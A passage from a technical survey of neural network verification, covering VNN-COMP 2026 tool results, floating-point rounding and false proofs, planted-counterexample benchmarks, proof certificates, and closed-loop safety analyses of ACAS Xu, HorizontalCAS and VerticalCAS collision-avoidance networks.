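| Tool | Kind of limits | Splits? | Machine | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | linear, tuned slopes | yes | GPU | 139 | 47 |
| Vibecheck | several kinds | yes | GPU | 139 | 47 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes | yes | GPU | 139 | 47 |
| CORA | zonotopes | yes | GPU | 137 | 47 |
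| nnenum | star sets and others | yes | processor only | 139 | 44 |
| NNV | star sets | yes | GPU, unused by the star sets | 130 | 47 |
| Agate | intervals | yes | GPU | 85 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | linear, tuned slopes | no | processor only | 54 | 38 |

SuperSimple helps measure what branching adds. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, wrote it as a baseline. If its search for a counterexample fails, it tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and then stops without branching. This solved 92 instances, or 49.5%. It found most of the counterexamples but only 39% of the proofs. nnenum completed all 139 proofs on the same type of machine, so the lack of a GPU does not explain the gap. Branching probably explains most of it, though nnenum also uses different limits.

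The missing proofs are mostly for large input regions. If the instances are numbered by property and then by network, as assumed earlier, SuperSimple did not prove property 1 on any of the 45 networks, and at least 48 of its 54 proofs are for properties 3 and 4, whose input regions are narrow.

Agate takes the opposite approach, splitting the inputs many times but using basic intervals, which give the crudest limits. Its author, David Shriver, describes it as an early version. It proved 85 instances, 31 more than SuperSimple did with much tighter limits. A bug spoiled its counterexamples but did not affect the proofs. Agate had the advantage of a GPU, so the comparison is rough, but the result fits the explanation of why splitting works well with five inputs. Basic intervals are not always enough, though, since Agate finished only 3 of the 45 proofs of property 1 in the time allowed.

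The leading tools needed far less than the 116 seconds on property 1. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds per network, Vibecheck between 3.3 and 5.4, and α,β-CROWN around 2. These times exclude startup, which takes PyRAT 7.5 seconds and α,β-CROWN 5.6. In 2017, Reluplex took 2.7 hours on average to prove property 1.

### A verifier written with an AI coding assistant

Vibecheck came second overall, with 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0. PyRAT came third with 1,813.6. In the main track, Vibecheck settled 3,108 of 3,373 instances and α,β-CROWN settled 3,164.

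Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University describe Vibecheck as "vibe-coded", meaning that they told an AI system what the program should do and let it write the code. They used Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, mostly with the model Opus 4.8, and the work took two months. The program combines bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, tuned slopes in the style of α-CROWN and a solver for either-or choices. Wehbe and Bak say that its GPU-based branch-and-bound solver is "maybe new". Other groups had already published the rest of the methods.

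Vibecheck suggests that specialists with such an assistant can now reproduce, in two months, most of the performance of a verifier that several research groups have developed since 2018. It is not evidence that a beginner could do the same, because both men also work on nnenum and Bak is one of the competition's organisers. It is unclear from their short description how much of the design came from the two researchers and how much from the model.

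Vibecheck received no penalties in the main track. This is some reassurance about its AI-written code, but the competition can detect a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample.

### How much of the gain is hardware?

The clearest evidence comes from tests that changed only the number of cores. Tran and colleagues ran their exact star method on property 3 and network 2-8. It took 790 seconds on one core, compared with 653 for Reluplex, but 80 seconds on ten cores and 31 on ninety. Exact stars therefore beat Reluplex on this network only because they ran in parallel, and going from ten cores to ninety made them only about 2.6 times faster.

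The approximate star method ran on one core, as Reluplex did, and took a sixty-fourth of the time over the eleven networks, so extra cores cannot explain its speedup.

Wang and colleagues evaluated Neurify on a server with eight cores. The Reluplex times they list for properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 are 17 to 22% longer than those in the 2017 paper, so they seem to have rerun Reluplex on their own server. Neurify's total gain was at least a factor of 59. Full use of all eight cores would explain a factor of eight at most, which leaves a factor of seven or more for the better method.

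For 2026, nnenum gives the best estimate because it uses no GPU. Its 45 proofs of property 1 took about eight minutes on a machine with 64 virtual cores. Reluplex spent 394,517 seconds on 41 of those networks, roughly 800 times as long. Perfect use of the cores would explain a factor of 64, leaving about 12 for better algorithms and faster individual cores. The algorithms probably contributed more than that, since ninety cores made the exact star method only about 25 times faster.

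It is harder to tell how much GPUs helped, because the tools that use them also compute different bounds. On the first instance, nnenum finished in 1.0 second and α,β-CROWN in 2.4. nnenum's slowest proof of property 1 took 77.5 seconds, while PyRAT completed the same proof in 1.9 seconds on a machine that had a GPU and cost about the same.

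## Can a verified result be wrong?

A verifier can return "holds" for a property that fails, because of rounding errors or a bug in its code. Even a correct proof may not apply to the software that runs on an aircraft, because the proof is about a network that computes with exact real numbers, and the aircraft's computer would round its results.

### One neuron that rounding breaks

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps about 7 significant digits in single precision (32 bits) and about 16 in double precision (64 bits). Around 100 million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart. Take this network, with x from 1 to 2:

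h = ReLU(x + 100,000,000), y = h − 100,000,000

In exact arithmetic, y equals x, so a verifier can correctly prove that y is at least 1. But in single precision, x + 100,000,000 rounds back to 100,000,000, so y is 0 and the running network violates the proved property for every input in the region.

Rounding can also produce a false proof. A verifier that worked in single precision would calculate that y is always 0 and report that y never exceeds 0.5, although the true outputs range from 1 to 2.

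The constant in this example is unrealistically large, and rounding errors in the collision-avoidance networks should be far smaller. If a neuron adds 50 products whose absolute values total 10, the usual bound on the rounding error is about 0.00003 in single precision and less than a trillionth in double precision. Later layers can enlarge these errors, but they matter only where two scores are almost equal or a proof holds by a very small margin.

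### What Reluplex did about rounding

Reluplex uses double precision, and its rounding errors build up over the millions of pivots that a large query can take. Katz and colleagues therefore kept the original equations for comparison. After every 5,000 pivots, their program put the current values of the non-basic variables into the original equations, recalculated the other variables and added up the differences:

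error = Σ |stored value − value from the original equations|

If the total exceeded 10⁻⁶, the program rebuilt the tableau. It started from the original equations and reached the same set of basic variables in a short series of pivots, which caused less rounding than the longer series used in the search. Most experiments needed two or fewer rebuilds. The program also tried to avoid pivots that divide by extremely small numbers.

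Katz and colleagues say that these safeguards increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness. The error check compares the variables' current values, but an UNSAT answer also depends on their limits. Suppose the true upper limit of a ReLU's input is 0.0000001 and rounding turns it into −0.0000001. The solver then treats the ReLU as inactive and discards the active case, along with any counterexample in it. The error check might not detect this error. As future work, Katz and colleagues suggest replaying the solver's results in exact arithmetic, or having it output proofs that another program could check.

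### The network that runs

Researchers searched for inputs where the proof had almost no margin, and found some for which an image classifier changed its answer when run in floating point, although a verifier had certified that it would not. Others deliberately built networks in which rounding hides a behaviour from the verifier. These results show that a proved property may not hold when the program runs, but they do not suggest that such failures are common in ordinary use.

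Two programs can also compute different scores from the same weights if they add the same numbers in a different order. In single precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

A designer can allow for rounding errors by asking for a stronger property. The verifier then proves that COC's score is above the best turn's score by a margin, say 0.001, that is larger than rounding in the running network can ever add up to. Such proofs take more work, and they fail close to the borders between advisories.

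A verifier can also guard against rounding error in its own calculations by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. In the example above, h then lies between 100,000,000 and 100,000,008, so y lies between 0 and 8. This range contains the exact outputs, 1 to 2, and the 0 that the single-precision network returns, so the verifier rightly can no longer prove that y is at least 1. The range is certain to contain the running network's output only if that network uses the same precision and does the same operations in the same order.

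PyRAT's developers say it is sound in floating point on a CPU. They don't claim this for its GPU mode, and PyRAT's machine at VNN-COMP 2026 had a GPU, so some of its proofs there may lack protection against rounding errors. α,β-CROWN runs in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point, and its developers claim no such protection in their description of it in the competition report.

### How the competition checks a counterexample

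Rounding can also change the result when the organisers run a counterexample through the network. Earlier competitions therefore accepted counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by no more than a small fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem the tools were solving.

If y = 3 − ReLU(x) and x ranges from 0 to 2, the lowest value of y is 1, so the property that y stays above 0.99995 holds. But with an input tolerance of 0.0001, the organisers have to accept x = 2.0001, where y is 0.9999, as a counterexample. If one tool submits that counterexample and another proves the property, both answers count as correct, because the tolerance enlarges the input region for counterexamples but not for proofs.

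In 2026, a submitted input had to lie exactly within the region. The organisers ignored any outputs the tool reported and ran the input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for executing networks. What happened next depended on the outputs:

- If they broke the property exactly, the tool received 10 points, and any tool that had answered "holds" lost 150.
- If they broke it only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still received 10 points, but no other tool lost any.
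- Otherwise, the tool that submitted the counterexample lost 150 points.

Two contradictory answers can both earn points, and the published totals contain at least one such case. On a benchmark of 50 adaptive cruise control instances, α,β-CROWN proved 34 and found counterexamples for the other 16, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. So on at least one instance, α,β-CROWN reported that the property holds and Vibecheck reported that it fails, yet neither received a penalty. Under the rules, this can happen only if the counterexample relied on the output tolerance.

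Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline verdicts still depend on the reference software, which does its own rounding. Using the same version makes the verdict repeatable, but a different version or processor might change it.

### The errors of 2026

In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers count these two faults together.

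| Tool | Errors | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | safeNLP 54, three other benchmarks 4 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | distribution shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
| SobolBox | 2 | cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Agate's total of 955 penalties is high, but it is weak evidence that the tool's proofs are wrong. David Shriver, its author, attributes the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug, since fixed, in the code that prepared them for submission. The bug may not explain all the penalties. On a benchmark of power-grid networks, Agate drew 15 penalties, while α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 instances and found counterexamples for only 6, so at least eight of Agate's penalties were on instances that α,β-CROWN had proved.

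For the other tools, the totals sometimes narrow down what went wrong. On ACAS Xu, 47 instances have counterexamples, and ACT found valid ones for 46. At most one of ACT's three penalties can concern the remaining instance, so at least two were for false alarms, in which the tool reported a counterexample to a property that holds. False alarms are less dangerous than false proofs.

NeuralSAT's errors could be more serious. It proved 390 of the 418 safeNLP properties that hold, leaving 28, so at least 58 of its 86 penalties were on properties that fail. It either declared those properties proved or reported a violation without a valid counterexample, and the totals do not show which.

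### Errors that no other tool can expose

If one tool returns "holds" and another runs out of time, their results do not conflict. If the second returns "fails", the organisers require it to supply a valid counterexample, and without one the first result stands. A false proof is therefore exposed only when someone finds an input that breaks the property. A correct answer earns 10 points and an answer shown to be wrong loses 150, so guessing "holds" gains points on average if the chance of being caught is below one in sixteen.

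In 2023, the Marabou team reported proofs for every instance of a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier. No participant found a counterexample to any instance. According to *SoundnessBench*, the results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an external solver.

In 2026, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales that finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 instances of the same transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. Again nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received the top score. Its answers may all be right, since the benchmark's makers had removed instances where a strong search found a violation. But its lead is surprising enough to need independent confirmation, because on the more conventional image classifiers in the cifar100 benchmark, ACT proved only 35 instances and α,β-CROWN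 proved 127.

Agreement between tools is better evidence if they work differently. Five tools, which between them use linear bounds, zonotopes and star sets, each proved all 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold. All five are unlikely to have made the same mistake. Agreement between SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN counts for less because both use the same library to calculate bounds.

A developer can also find some verifier bugs without a counterexample, by running the network on random inputs from the region and checking that every neuron's value lies within the limits the verifier calculated. A value outside those limits reveals a bug even if the property holds. ACT includes such a check. It can miss limits that are wrong only in a small part of the region, for the same reason that sampling can miss a counterexample.

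### Planting the counterexamples

SoundnessBench includes properties with deliberately planted counterexamples, so a verifier that declares any of these properties proved is wrong. The hard part is hiding the counterexample from the verifier's first search, because a verifier that finds it there never runs its proof code.

Each instance concerns local robustness around an input x₀ with a known correct class. *SoundnessBench* describes how its makers train a network with a hidden fault:

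1. Pick a random point within the permitted distance of x₀, but not too close to it, and a random wrong class for that point.
2. Train the network to give the wrong class at the chosen point.
3. At the same time, search for other inputs near x₀ that the network gets wrong, and train it to classify those correctly.
4. After training, discard the instance if a stronger search finds the planted point or another counterexample, or if the network does not give the wrong class at the planted point.

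Steps 2 and 3 pull against each other. The makers found that if the wrong class won by a wide margin at the planted point, searches could find it more easily. They therefore used a training penalty that stops once the wrong class leads by a small amount λ:

penalty = max(0, score of correct class − score of wrong class + λ)

Training on only the latest search results also failed, because correcting new errors brought old ones back. Training on the results of several recent rounds together solved this. The outcome resembles the narrow spike built earlier from a few ReLUs, but it is produced by training rather than by hand.

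The original benchmark has 26 networks with a total of 206 hidden counterexamples. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Some of the benchmark's makers also develop α,β-CROWN.

Every SoundnessBench instance at VNN-COMP 2025 had a counterexample, and Kaulen and colleagues warned that any claim of a proof probably meant a bug. But a developer who knows this can have the tool never answer "holds" on the benchmark. The original design prevents that by including instances without planted counterexamples. The 2026 set seems to do the same, since five tools each proved 14 of its 60 instances and none of them found counterexamples for more than 45.

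α,β-CROWN settled 59 of the 60 instances. On the remaining one it received a penalty, which cost it first place on its own team's benchmark. NeuralSAT received eight. These are the sort of failures the benchmark is meant to reveal, but each could also be an invalid counterexample.

Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, builds its networks from random logic formulas instead of training them. It uses 100 formulas, 50 with a solution and 50 without, and each network has a counterexample exactly when its formula has a solution. The correct answer for each network is therefore known in advance. The 2026 organisers did not yet use such known answers for scoring, but they plan to explore doing so.

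### Proofs that another program can check

Testing a verifier on problems with planted counterexamples can reveal a bug, but it cannot confirm any particular answer about an aircraft network. Certificates like Marabou's make that possible, because a much smaller program, the checker, uses them to confirm that every branch of the search the verifier ruled out contains no counterexample.

Bunel and colleagues' small example shows how the checker uses the multipliers recorded for a branch. The network is

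s₁ = x₁ + x₂, s₂ = −x₁ − x₂, y = −r₁ − r₂

with both inputs between −2 and 2, and a counterexample needs y to be −5 or less. In the branch where the first ReLU is active, s₁ is at least 0, and the checker goes through these steps:

1. Multiply s₁ − x₁ − x₂ = 0 and s₂ + x₁ + x₂ = 0 by 1 and add them. This gives s₁ + s₂ = 0, so s₂ is at most 0.
2. Apply the ReLU rule. Since s₂ is at most 0, r₂ is 0.
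3. Take the equation y + r₁ + r₂ = 0. With y at most −5, r₁ at most 4 and r₂ equal to 0, the left side is at most −1. It cannot equal 0, so the branch contains no counterexample.

The checker also confirms that the branches together cover every case. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints is contradictory.

The checker only has to multiply, add and compare, so it can afford exact fractions. The verifier can still search in floating point, because a badly rounded multiplier cannot produce a false proof. Suppose it records 0.999 instead of 1 for the second equation in step 1. The inputs no longer cancel completely:

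s₁ + 0.999·s₂ − 0.001·(x₁ + x₂) = 0

But x₁ + x₂ is at most 4, so s₂ is at most about 0.004 and y is at least about −4.004, which still rules out −5. If the multiplier were much less accurate, the checker would find no contradiction and reject the certificate.

Marabou's certificates are large. An average ACAS Xu certificate has about 13,000 closed branches with 305 multipliers each, so certifying one property of a 53 KB network takes about four million numbers, or 32 MB. Checking a branch takes roughly one multiplication per weight, or about 170 million for the whole certificate. At a million exact multiplications a second, that would take about three minutes, though exact fractions can grow long and slow the checker down.

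A certificate guards against rounding errors and bugs in the verifier's search. It does not guard against mistakes in translating the network into equations, because the checker then confirms a proof about the wrong network. It also does not cover rounding errors in the running network, which still require a safety margin. *SoundnessBench* points out that a verifier that produces proofs offers no way to test the many tools that do not.

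VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates. Ladner and colleagues call requiring one for every "holds" answer a longer-term goal, and they cite growing research on the subject. This research includes a 2026 paper on generating and checking proofs by Matthew Dwyer and two developers of NeuralSAT, Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen. Yizhak Elboher and colleagues (2025) work on certificates for verifiers that use abstraction. Abstraction replaces the network with a simpler one that allows all of the original's outputs and possibly others. The certificate must prove that the simpler network has the property and that it does allow all of the original's outputs.

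## Do proved advisories keep the aircraft apart?

A proof about an advisory, even one with a checked certificate, does not show that the aircraft will stay apart. An encounter can last a minute or more, and the system issues an advisory every second. By following each advisory, the ownship changes the distance and angles that the network receives next. If the advisory has changed, a different network produces the next one.

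If the system alternates between strong left and strong right, each advisory satisfies a property that forbids COC, but the turns cancel out and the ownship flies almost straight. A bad advisory may also do no harm if the system corrects it a second later. A proof of safety therefore has to cover the closed loop of the network and the moving aircraft.

The usual measure of failure is a near mid-air collision (NMAC), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues put the chance that an NMAC is an actual collision below one in ten.

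### Advisories that leave a way out

One approach is to check whether each advisory leaves the aircraft an escape. In 2017, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues defined regions for checking this in the ACAS X table. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues adapted these regions to neural networks in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019). They tested VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system inspired by an early version of ACAS Xa. Its nine advisories tell the ownship to climb, descend, or avoid doing either. The variable τ is the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

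Take an ownship and an intruder in level flight at the same height, five seconds from losing horizontal separation. The system advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and the ownship accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8.04 feet per second squared. It reaches the target rate after 3.1 seconds. From then on, its height gain after t seconds is

25t − 25²/(2 × 8.04)

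After five seconds the vertical separation is 86 feet, which is inside the 100-foot limit, so the advisory is not safe if the ownship follows it to the end. But after one second the system can strengthen the advisory, so that the ownship accelerates at a third of gravity toward a climb rate of 2,500 feet per minute. The ownship is then 118 feet above the intruder at the five-second mark and still climbing. The first advisory is therefore "safeable", because a later advisory can still prevent the NMAC.

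To find the safeable region of an advisory, Julian and colleagues trace the two most extreme paths the ownship can take while complying with the advisory for one second, then continue with the strongest climb and the strongest descent available. If either keeps the aircraft apart, the intruder is in the safeable region.

If the system gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an encounter that starts in a safeable state stays in one and never ends in an NMAC. We can therefore check single advisories instead of whole sequences, by testing whether the network ever gives an unsafeable advisory where a safeable one exists.

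Reluplex accepts only linear constraints, and the edges of these regions are parabolas. The researchers therefore made three changes:

- They grouped the ownship's climb rates into bands of 2 feet per second and assumed the worst rate in each band.
- They replaced the parabolas with straight segments, placed so that the unsafeable region could only grow.
- They cut the result into slices of τ, each with one straight upper and one straight lower limit on the intruder's height.

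This produced 42,032 queries, which took 11 hours on nine threads. Reluplex proved 38,075 of them and found counterexamples for 3,957, or 9.4% (the paper prints 9.14%). About two-thirds of the counterexamples were COC advisories.

Some of the counterexamples are real faults. In one area, the network gives COC although an NMAC is imminent and another advisory could still prevent it. Other counterexamples arise because the requirement is too strict. In places, the region where a climb is unsafeable meets the region where a descent is unsafeable at a single point, and the network would have to switch between climb and descent advisories at exactly that point. Julian and colleagues accept that no network can do this everywhere. They suggest checking only states where at least two advisories are safeable, which would give the network some room to switch. The straight segments do not seem to cause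 the counterexamples, since a separate test found 1,476 of them whether the segments overstated or understated the unsafeable region.

A counterexample also does not show that any encounter would reach that state. If earlier advisories always keep encounters out of it, a bad advisory there does no harm. Checking whether they do requires following encounters from their beginning.

### Following every encounter forwards

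Julian and Kochenderfer did this for a version of VerticalCAS with smaller networks, and for HorizontalCAS, an open-source system with the same five turn advisories as ACAS Xu. Their method follows all encounters at once:

1. Divide the possible states into small boxes, called cells.
2. For each cell and each network, use a verifier to find every advisory the network might give somewhere in the cell.
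3. Mark the cells in which an encounter can begin.
4. For each marked cell and each advisory possible there, calculate a box containing every state the aircraft could be in one second later. Mark every cell that the box touches.
5. Repeat step 4 for the newly marked cells. If one of them contains an NMAC, the proof fails. If the set of marked cells stops changing and contains no NMAC, none can ever happen.

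Suppose a VerticalCAS cell covers intruders 200 to 210 feet above the ownship and ownship climb rates from −2 to 0 feet per second, and the intruder flies level. If the advisory makes the ownship accelerate downwards at 12.2 feet per second squared, the ownship drops 6.1 to 8.1 feet in the next second, which puts the intruder 206.1 to 218.1 feet above it. If the network might also advise a climb somewhere in this cell, the method must also account for the ownship accelerating upwards at the same rate, which would put the intruder 193.9 to 205.9 feet above it.

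The method treats any advisory possible in a cell as possible at every point in it, and it enlarges each result to whole cells. It therefore includes some encounters that cannot happen as well as those that can. A proof of safety is still trustworthy, but a failed proof may be a false alarm.

If the intruder flies level, VerticalCAS provably keeps the aircraft at least 390 feet apart in height at the moment they lose horizontal separation. The analysis used 653,600 cells, and the verifier ReluVal ran for 5.5 processor-hours. The proof still held when the ownship's acceleration could differ from its expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, though the guaranteed gap fell to 101 feet. The proof failed when the difference could reach 6 feet per second squared.

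The closed-loop proof is compatible with the thousands of violations on the other VerticalCAS networks. It covers different networks, considers only states that an encounter can reach, and assumes that the intruder flies level and the ownship is more predictable.

The proof failed when the pilot could respond up to three seconds late. Suppose the intruder is just above and the system advises a descent. If the pilot is still following an older advisory and climbs past the intruder, the system reverses its advisory to a climb, and this can repeat. When Julian and Kochenderfer added a rule against a second reversal, the proof succeeded again.

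HorizontalCAS, which has 40 networks, was harder to verify. The analysis needed 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion ReluVal queries and 227 processor-hours, even with the ownship's speed fixed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. The proof guarantees a separation of 1,046 feet if the intruder flies straight and the ownship turns at exactly the assumed rates.

The proof failed when turn rates were allowed to vary slightly more. Retraining the networks to alert more readily made the proof work with deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. The proof also failed when the aircraft had equal speeds, and when there were position errors of up to 5%. With the position errors, many cells allowed both strong left and strong right advisories, so the method could not rule out endless reversals like those in the example above.

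The researchers also tested how late HorizontalCAS could start issuing advisories. It could safely ignore intruders outside a circle of radius 6,800 feet, centred 4,800 feet ahead of the ownship. The proof failed for a circle of radius 6,000 feet centred 4,000 feet ahead.

### What happens between two checks

These analyses check the aircraft's positions once a second. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) raises this as an objection to an earlier closed-loop method. In the paper's test case, the aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second. If they approach head-on, they close 1,300 feet between checks, so one could cross the 1,000-foot width of the NMAC circle without being detected.

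Clavière and colleagues therefore compute bounds on the aircraft's entire path from one advisory to the next. They also account for the controller's computing time by having each advisory take effect one second after the measurement it is based on. They apply the method to the ACAS Xu networks for one pair of speeds, with both aircraft at the same altitude. The ownship detects the intruder 8,000 feet away, and the intruder then flies in a straight line.

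The HorizontalCAS proof holds despite this objection. Its aircraft approach each other at no more than 385 feet per second, so if they are at least 1,046 feet apart at two consecutive checks, they are never closer than about 850 feet in between.

### Searching backwards from a near collision

Bak and Tran set out to prove the 45 networks safe at all the speeds at which they have to work. They made the task manageable by starting from near mid-air collisions (NMACs) and working backwards, because NMACs fill only a circle of radius 500 feet, while encounters can begin anywhere around a circle of radius 60,760 feet.

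They also rounded the aircraft's state to a grid before passing it to the network. The network then receives a finite number of different inputs, so the method can run it on each one without bounding any neurons. This works for networks of any size or type, provided they have few inputs. The search has four steps:

1. Divide the NMACs into small sets by position, heading, speeds and last advisory.
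2. For each set, calculate exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier, given that the ownship was following that advisory.
3. Run the networks on every grid point in this earlier set, once for each of the five advisories that could have come before. Discard any part where the network would not have given the advisory assumed in step 2.
4. Repeat with what is left. If nothing is left, no encounter leads to those NMACs. If the set reaches beyond 60,760 feet, an encounter can begin normally and end in an NMAC.

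A proof obtained this way applies only to the system with rounding, but a failure can also occur in the original system. Bak and Tran checked this by replaying each failure on the networks without rounding. If the replay was safe, they refined the grid and searched again.

The assumptions all make the system's task easier than it would be in real flight. Its sensors are perfect, the ownship carries out every advisory exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies straight. When the advisory is COC, the ownship flies straight too. A failure under these assumptions therefore cannot be due to sensor noise or a slow pilot.

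The first attempt divided the NMACs into 1,267,200 sets. It usually found a real failure of the original system in less than a minute. Bak and Tran describe four failures from this and later searches, with speeds in feet per second:

| Ownship speed | Intruder speed | Altitudes | Length | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | same | 58 s | turned right once the intruder was in range, but too weakly |
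| 114 | 1,100 | same | 61 s | turned the ownship into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | different at first | 75 s | kept turning right in the final seconds |
| 111 | 390 | same | 159 s | switched from weak left to strong right just before the NMAC |

The ownship in the first case already had room to escape, although Bak and Tran suggest a longer range so that the turn can begin earlier. According to the starting positions they list, the intruder's path passed about 6,200 feet from the point where the turn began. A strong turn held from that moment would have kept the ownship within a circle about 5,400 feet across, more than 800 feet from the intruder's path.

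The second case is more worrying because the system caused the NMAC. By the same kind of calculation, the aircraft would have passed about 4,260 feet apart if neither had turned. The system gave COC for seven seconds, then advised right turns for 54 seconds, which brought the aircraft within 254 feet of each other.

The standard safety metric, the risk ratio, can hide such cases because it divides the overall probability of an NMAC with the system by the probability without it. A system can score well by preventing many NMACs and still cause a few that would not otherwise have happened.

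### What random simulation missed

Bak and Tran also simulated 150 million random encounters at equal altitude under the same assumptions. About 17 in every 1.5 million ended in an NMAC. In these failures, the ownship flew at 452 feet per second or slower and the intruder at 928 or faster. The backward search, however, found equal-altitude failures with the ownship at 882 feet per second and the intruder at 390. In another 150 million simulations where the aircraft began at different altitudes, only about seven failed.

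The search did prove safety in narrower conditions. When the ownship flies at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the rounded system is safe at every intruder speed in the range. This proof covered 3.7 million sets and took 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The proof failed for ownship speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and refining the grid led to the third failure in the table.

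Bak and Tran also check positions only once a second, and their aircraft can close at up to 2,400 feet per second. Their proofs therefore don't rule out an NMAC that begins and ends between two checks. This gap is probably small, because the search covers all starting positions and would usually catch a similar encounter that began a fraction of a second earlier. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

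Other researchers have analysed the same 45 networks in the closed loop, some using the star-set tools NNV and nnenum. According to Bak and Tran, the resulting proofs cover specific encounters with small sets of starting states.

### Why one system passed and the other failed

The HorizontalCAS proof and the ACAS Xu failures involve different networks at different speeds. Bak and Tran also ran their search on the ACAS Xu networks at the HorizontalCAS speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, the only pair of speeds that both studies tested. The search proved the rounded system safe in 61 seconds, which agrees with the HorizontalCAS result.

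In all four failures in the table, the intruder was faster than the ownship, and in two of them it was about 8 and 10 times as fast. A slow aircraft is less able to correct a bad turn before a fast intruder arrives. This situation does not arise in HorizontalCAS, where the ownship is always faster than the intruder.

Bak and Tran tested only the networks, not the original table, so they have not shown that compression made the system unsafe, despite their paper's title. The table might fail in the same encounters, since its designers weighed the risk of an NMAC against the drawbacks of alerting and did not require the risk to be zero.

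The fourth failure does seem to come from the networks. An intruder directly behind the ownship has a bearing of either −π or π, which are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. The system switched from weak left to strong right just as the bearing jumped between these values, and Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, suspect that the same jump makes HorizontalCAS networks less accurate. They suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which have no jump. Replaying the four encounters with the table in control would show which failures come from compression.

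### Correcting the network from the table

A safety net combines a network with a small table of corrections to reproduce the original table's advisories. Mathieu Damour and colleagues introduced the idea for ACAS Xu in 2021. Christensen and colleagues report that, for equal altitudes and one pair of speeds, they divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes. They used verifiers to try to prove that the network's advisories in each box were consistent with the original table. Where no proof succeeded, the system stored the original table's entries and used them in flight instead of the network.

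Christensen and colleagues used a simpler check to build safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They ran the networks at every grid point of the original tables and stored the correct advisory wherever a network gave the wrong one.

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
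| Size of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

In flight, the system rounds the state to the nearest grid point and checks for a correction there. If there is none, it uses the network's output. This takes less than 50 microseconds on an ordinary processor, and the result agrees with the table at every grid point by construction.

The guarantee is only weak evidence of how well the system handles states between grid points. In HorizontalCAS, neighbouring grid values of each angle are 9 degrees apart. The original design interpolates between them, while this safety net uses the nearest one. Damour and colleagues' boxes cover the states in between but make the proof harder.

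The memory saving is also smaller than it looks, because Christensen and colleagues compare their totals with the 4 GiB needed for the much larger ACAS X tables. Julian and Kochenderfer report that the score tables for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS take only 40.6 MB and 1.22 GB, so the reductions are roughly eightfold and fivefold.

Even those figures make the safety nets look better than they are, because the nets store only the best advisory and discard the scores. A plain list of the best advisories, with one byte per grid point, would take about 2.1 MiB for HorizontalCAS and 35 MiB for VerticalCAS, without a network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the VerticalCAS safety net to about 20 MiB. They also estimate that the full ACAS Xu has about 1.2 billion states for each network to cover. Compression would matter more there, but they have not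 built a safety net of that size.

ACAS X also averages the scores over the states the aircraft might be in, and it combines the scores for several intruders to choose one advisory. It can do neither if the scores are discarded and only a list of best advisories remains.

Agreement with the table also does not prove that the aircraft stay apart, because a safety net reproduces any mistakes in the table. But the safety net rounds its inputs, so Bak and Tran's backward search could analyse it directly, and a proof would then apply to the system that flies.

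### Where regulators stand

Safety nets are partly a response to certification rules. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, developers must show that a program does exactly what its specification requires. Clavière and colleagues point out that a neural network's specification is usually just a set of examples. They therefore propose proving the safety of the whole system, without a separate specification for the network. Christensen and colleagues instead treat the table as a complete specification and check the network against every entry.

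ACAS X gained approval without neural networks. According to a review by Katz and colleagues, standards bodies in the United States and Europe agree on the required performance, and the published standard includes the decision logic as program code. Regulators then tell manufacturers how to implement it. The evidence comes from simulation and flight tests, which for ACAS Xa included 279 scripted encounters and nine months of operational flights. A manufacturer that replaced the table with a network would presumably depart from the published logic and need a new basis for approval.

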